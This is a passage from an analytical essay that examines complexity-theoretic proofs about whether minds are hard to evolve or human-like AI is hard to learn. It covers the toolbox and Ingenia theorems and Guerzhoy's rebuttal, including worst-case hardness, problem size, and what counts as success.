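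This answer is convincing against someone who explains toolboxes only by saying that evolution made them. But it makes the theorem poor evidence that minds were hard to evolve. Rich and colleagues say they have shown only that the toolbox theory is incomplete, not that it is false. If the missing piece is that real environments are favourable, evolving a toolbox may have been fairly easy.

The 2020 paper extends the result to two other theories, one that the mind consists entirely of specialised modules and one that it makes the best use of limited computing resources. Rich and colleagues reduce another NP-hard problem to each, and argue that under all these theories, thinking is easy only because evolution has already done the hard computation.

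They also prove that classically rational minds, which always choose the action with the highest expected value, are tractable to evolve. Such a mind can search through every possible action with one short program that stays the same length however complicated the world becomes. Evolution would only have to find that program, but the mind running it would be impossibly slow.

This case shows unusually clearly how description length, search and running time differ. But "tractable to evolve" has a weak meaning here because, as in Levin's universal search, the work of finding the program counts as a constant, however large it is. Rich and colleagues acknowledge that such minds might have been impossible to evolve for other reasons.

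They would bet that evolution did only part of the work of producing minds, which would then have to configure their own strategies by learning.

### The Ingenia theorem

In 2024, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, turned to machine learning. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. They define her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, as follows:

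- Given: a whole number K and a way of sampling from a distribution D.
- Task: find a description, of length at most K, of an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Each sample from D pairs a situation s with the behaviour b that a person showed in it. Ingenia can have as many samples as she has time to use. K limits the size of her program, and n is the size of a situation's description.

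B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that count as human-like in situation s. If there are 100 possible behaviours and 20 of them are human-like, a program that picks at random succeeds 20% of the time. Ingenia's program has to beat this by a margin of ε(n), which can be very small as long as it doesn't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. With n = 1,000 and a margin of 1/n², a success rate of 20.0001% would be enough. Her learning method may also fail most of the time, since its required probability of success, δ(n), can be just as small.

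Under the Ingenia theorem, AI-by-Learning is intractable even on these generous terms. The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be NP-hard. A solver receives samples, each made up of a string of bits and a one-bit answer. Either some short, efficient program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver has to work out which.

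Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method that worked on every distribution. She could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance in four steps:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours.
2. Run the learning method on the samples.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh samples.
4. If it beats chance, a perfect short program exists. If repeated attempts all fail, it almost certainly doesn't.

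If the program's advantage over chance were one percentage point, 100,000 fresh samples would normally be enough to detect it. A fast learning method would therefore give a fast solution to an NP-hard problem, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

Guerzhoy (2026) divides sceptical arguments about AI into arguments that a task is not computable, that it is intractable, and that learning it takes too much data. The Ingenia theorem is about the difficulty of computation, not a shortage of data. If the right program has at most 1,000 bits, about 6,600 examples are almost always enough to ensure that any program within that limit is at least 90% accurate if it fits them all. Finding one that fits may still mean searching through 10^301 candidates.

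The abstract of *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* concludes that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys" of human cognition.

### Guerzhoy's rebuttal

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy accepts that no fast method can learn every distribution. But in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he objects that the letter D refers to human behaviour in the explanation, while in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently.

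If D can be any such distribution, AI-by-Learning is the problem of learning an arbitrary pattern from examples, which researchers have known since the 1980s can be intractable. If D is human behaviour, nobody has shown that Perfect-vs-Chance reduces to AI-by-Learning. Ingenia's method may work on everything people do and still fail on the strings in Hirahara's problem.

A 2024 report in Neerlandistiek of a talk by van Rooij describes the theorem more accurately than the abstract does. According to the report, learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

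Guerzhoy also points out that the proof would work just as well with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in place of human behaviour. It would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although computers do it well. A similar substitution would also imply that a computer can't learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

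Guerzhoy argues that human behaviour has a great deal of structure, which counts against repairing the proof by claiming that behaviour is so varied that it is almost arbitrary. People's chess moves mostly follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. The requirement that a computer can sample from D efficiently rules out very little. It even allows a world in which everyone answers every question with the output of a cryptographic scrambling function.

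A better reply is that people can carry out such functions with pen and paper, so part of their behaviour may be unlearnable. Guerzhoy raises several difficulties with this. Learning may become much easier if the data include the person's working, and the task may become unnatural if they don't. No learner can predict messages encrypted with a secret random key that it never sees, for example, but that has no bearing on whether it can learn to think like a person. Most of the complicated procedures that people follow also probably exist as computer programs already, and a learner that had seen those programs wouldn't have to rediscover them from inputs and outputs.

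A learner can also start with useful assumptions, called inductive biases. A convolutional network, the kind behind the 2012 ImageNet breakthrough, looks for the same small patterns everywhere in an image. This helps with photographs but would be useless for scrambled codes. Guerzhoy says that ignoring inductive biases isn't itself an error in the published proof. But anyone trying to prove that human behaviour is intractable to learn would have to show that no suitable bias makes it easier to learn. We may never find the right biases for human-like AI, but that wouldn't prove that none exist.

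Van Rooij and colleagues called their result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task because they gave Ingenia ideal conditions. Guerzhoy answers that they made her task easier in some ways but possibly much harder in another, because they required her method to work on every distribution. He doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is learnable.

In 2026, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* restated the theorem without answering this objection, and added that the Sun will die before machine learning produces AGI. It also argued that existing models of the mind are either efficient but narrow, or general but intractable. That argument gives us reason to doubt that anyone has yet explained general intelligence, but it doesn't prove that nobody can build it.

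### Which cases, and what size?

The toolbox theorem and the Ingenia theorem both concern the worst case, which can be very different from the usual one. For example, a host deciding whom to invite under conditions such as "invite Ann or leave out Bob" faces a problem that is NP-hard in general, but there is a fast method if no condition mentions more than two people. Guerzhoy uses the mathematical form of this example to show that a hard problem can have easy special cases. The environments in the toolbox proof encode fire-station problems, and the distributions in the Ingenia proof may be as patternless as a cipher. Nobody has shown that either resembles the conditions under which brains evolved or children learn.

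The philosopher Richard Samuels complained that nearly every interesting computational problem about the mind is intractable in the worst case, so calling a problem intractable tells us little. Rich and colleagues answer that a worst case shows theorists which conditions they still have to rule out. That is a good reason to do the analysis, but the worst case still doesn't predict how hard the problem will be in practice.

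Arguments that minds are easy to produce often make the opposite mistake and generalise from the best case. For example, maximising the number of ones in a string and guessing a word letter by letter are about as easy as a search can be. We need to know how hard the search is in the cases that actually arise.

NP-hardness also concerns how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, but a human mind has one particular size. Rich and colleagues describe a method that takes 2^n steps, with n = 60, on a machine that performs 1,000 steps a second. That is about 10^18 steps, or 37 million years. (They give the number of steps as 10^20, which would take over three billion years.) A machine that performs 10^18 steps a second would finish in about a second, but at n = 120 it would need about three times the present age of the universe. Without knowing which n corresponds to a human mind,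 we can't tell from the growth rate whether producing one is feasible.

For the same reason, a polynomial running time doesn't guarantee that minds are easy to produce. A method that takes n^10 steps is tractable by definition, but with n = 10,000 it needs 10^40 steps, close to Cotra's estimate of the computation performed by all of evolution. Evolution's success with humans also doesn't show how quickly the difficulty would increase for more capable minds.

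### How good, and under which definition?

Minds don't have to be perfect, so we would learn little from a proof that perfection is intractable. Both theorems seem to cover imperfect minds too. Rich and colleagues prove that finding a toolbox is NP-hard for any fixed minimum score above zero, even 1%. But a low minimum score can still require perfection wherever success is possible. If 99% of situations have no satisfactory action, a toolbox has to choose a satisfactory action in every remaining situation to score 1%.

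Scoring reasonably well compared with the best possible toolbox can be easier. If there are ten actions, one of them must be satisfactory in at least a tenth of the situations where any action is. An animal that always took that action would do at least a tenth as well as the best toolbox, or at least half as well if there were only two actions. Always taking the same action is hardly intelligent, but selection could start from it.

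AI-by-Learning requires even less, which is a serious problem for the claim that it describes human behaviour. Suppose the situation is an unfinished English text, the behaviour is the next letter somebody types, and only that letter counts as right. Guessing at random from 26 letters succeeds about 4% of the time. A program that always guesses "e" succeeds about 12% of the time, so it meets the requirement, and language models do far better. Real human behaviour is therefore easy to predict slightly better than chance. The theorem is true only because D can include distributions that are much less predictable than people.

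Someone who argues that minds are easy to produce has to be equally careful about what counts as success. Code that copies itself, a worm that finds food and a person who can cope with an unfamiliar city are all "good enough" at something. Showing that evolution easily produces self-copying code doesn't show that it easily produces human minds.

These results also depend on the choice of formal model. Under the 2020 definitions, toolboxes are hard to evolve and classically rational minds are easy to evolve, although a classically rational mind would be useless in practice. The difference arises because evolution has to find the responses in the toolbox model, whereas a classically rational mind has to compute them itself. The toolbox model also assumes that evolution must find a finished set of responses, but selection could produce a brain that learns some of them during its life. The simplicity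 argument depends on a modelling choice too, since its description of selection omits the physical world.

### Proofs that rule out too much

We can check any proof of hardness by asking whether it would also rule out something that already exists. The Ingenia theorem fails this check if we read it as a claim about a particular task, because the same argument would rule out image classifiers.

The toolbox theorem does better, because Rich and colleagues don't claim that toolboxes can't exist. But people already solve very similar problems. The toolbox's heuristics resemble decision trees, which statisticians often fit to medical and financial records. Finding the smallest tree that fits the data is NP-hard, but simple methods routinely find trees that are good enough to use. That makes it more plausible that evolution could find useful heuristics without solving the general problem.

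We can test arguments that minds are easy to produce by applying the same reasoning to something we know is hard. By the reasoning of the simplicity argument, winning a lottery jackpot would be easy, because a lottery draw is a simple process that regularly produces jackpot winners.
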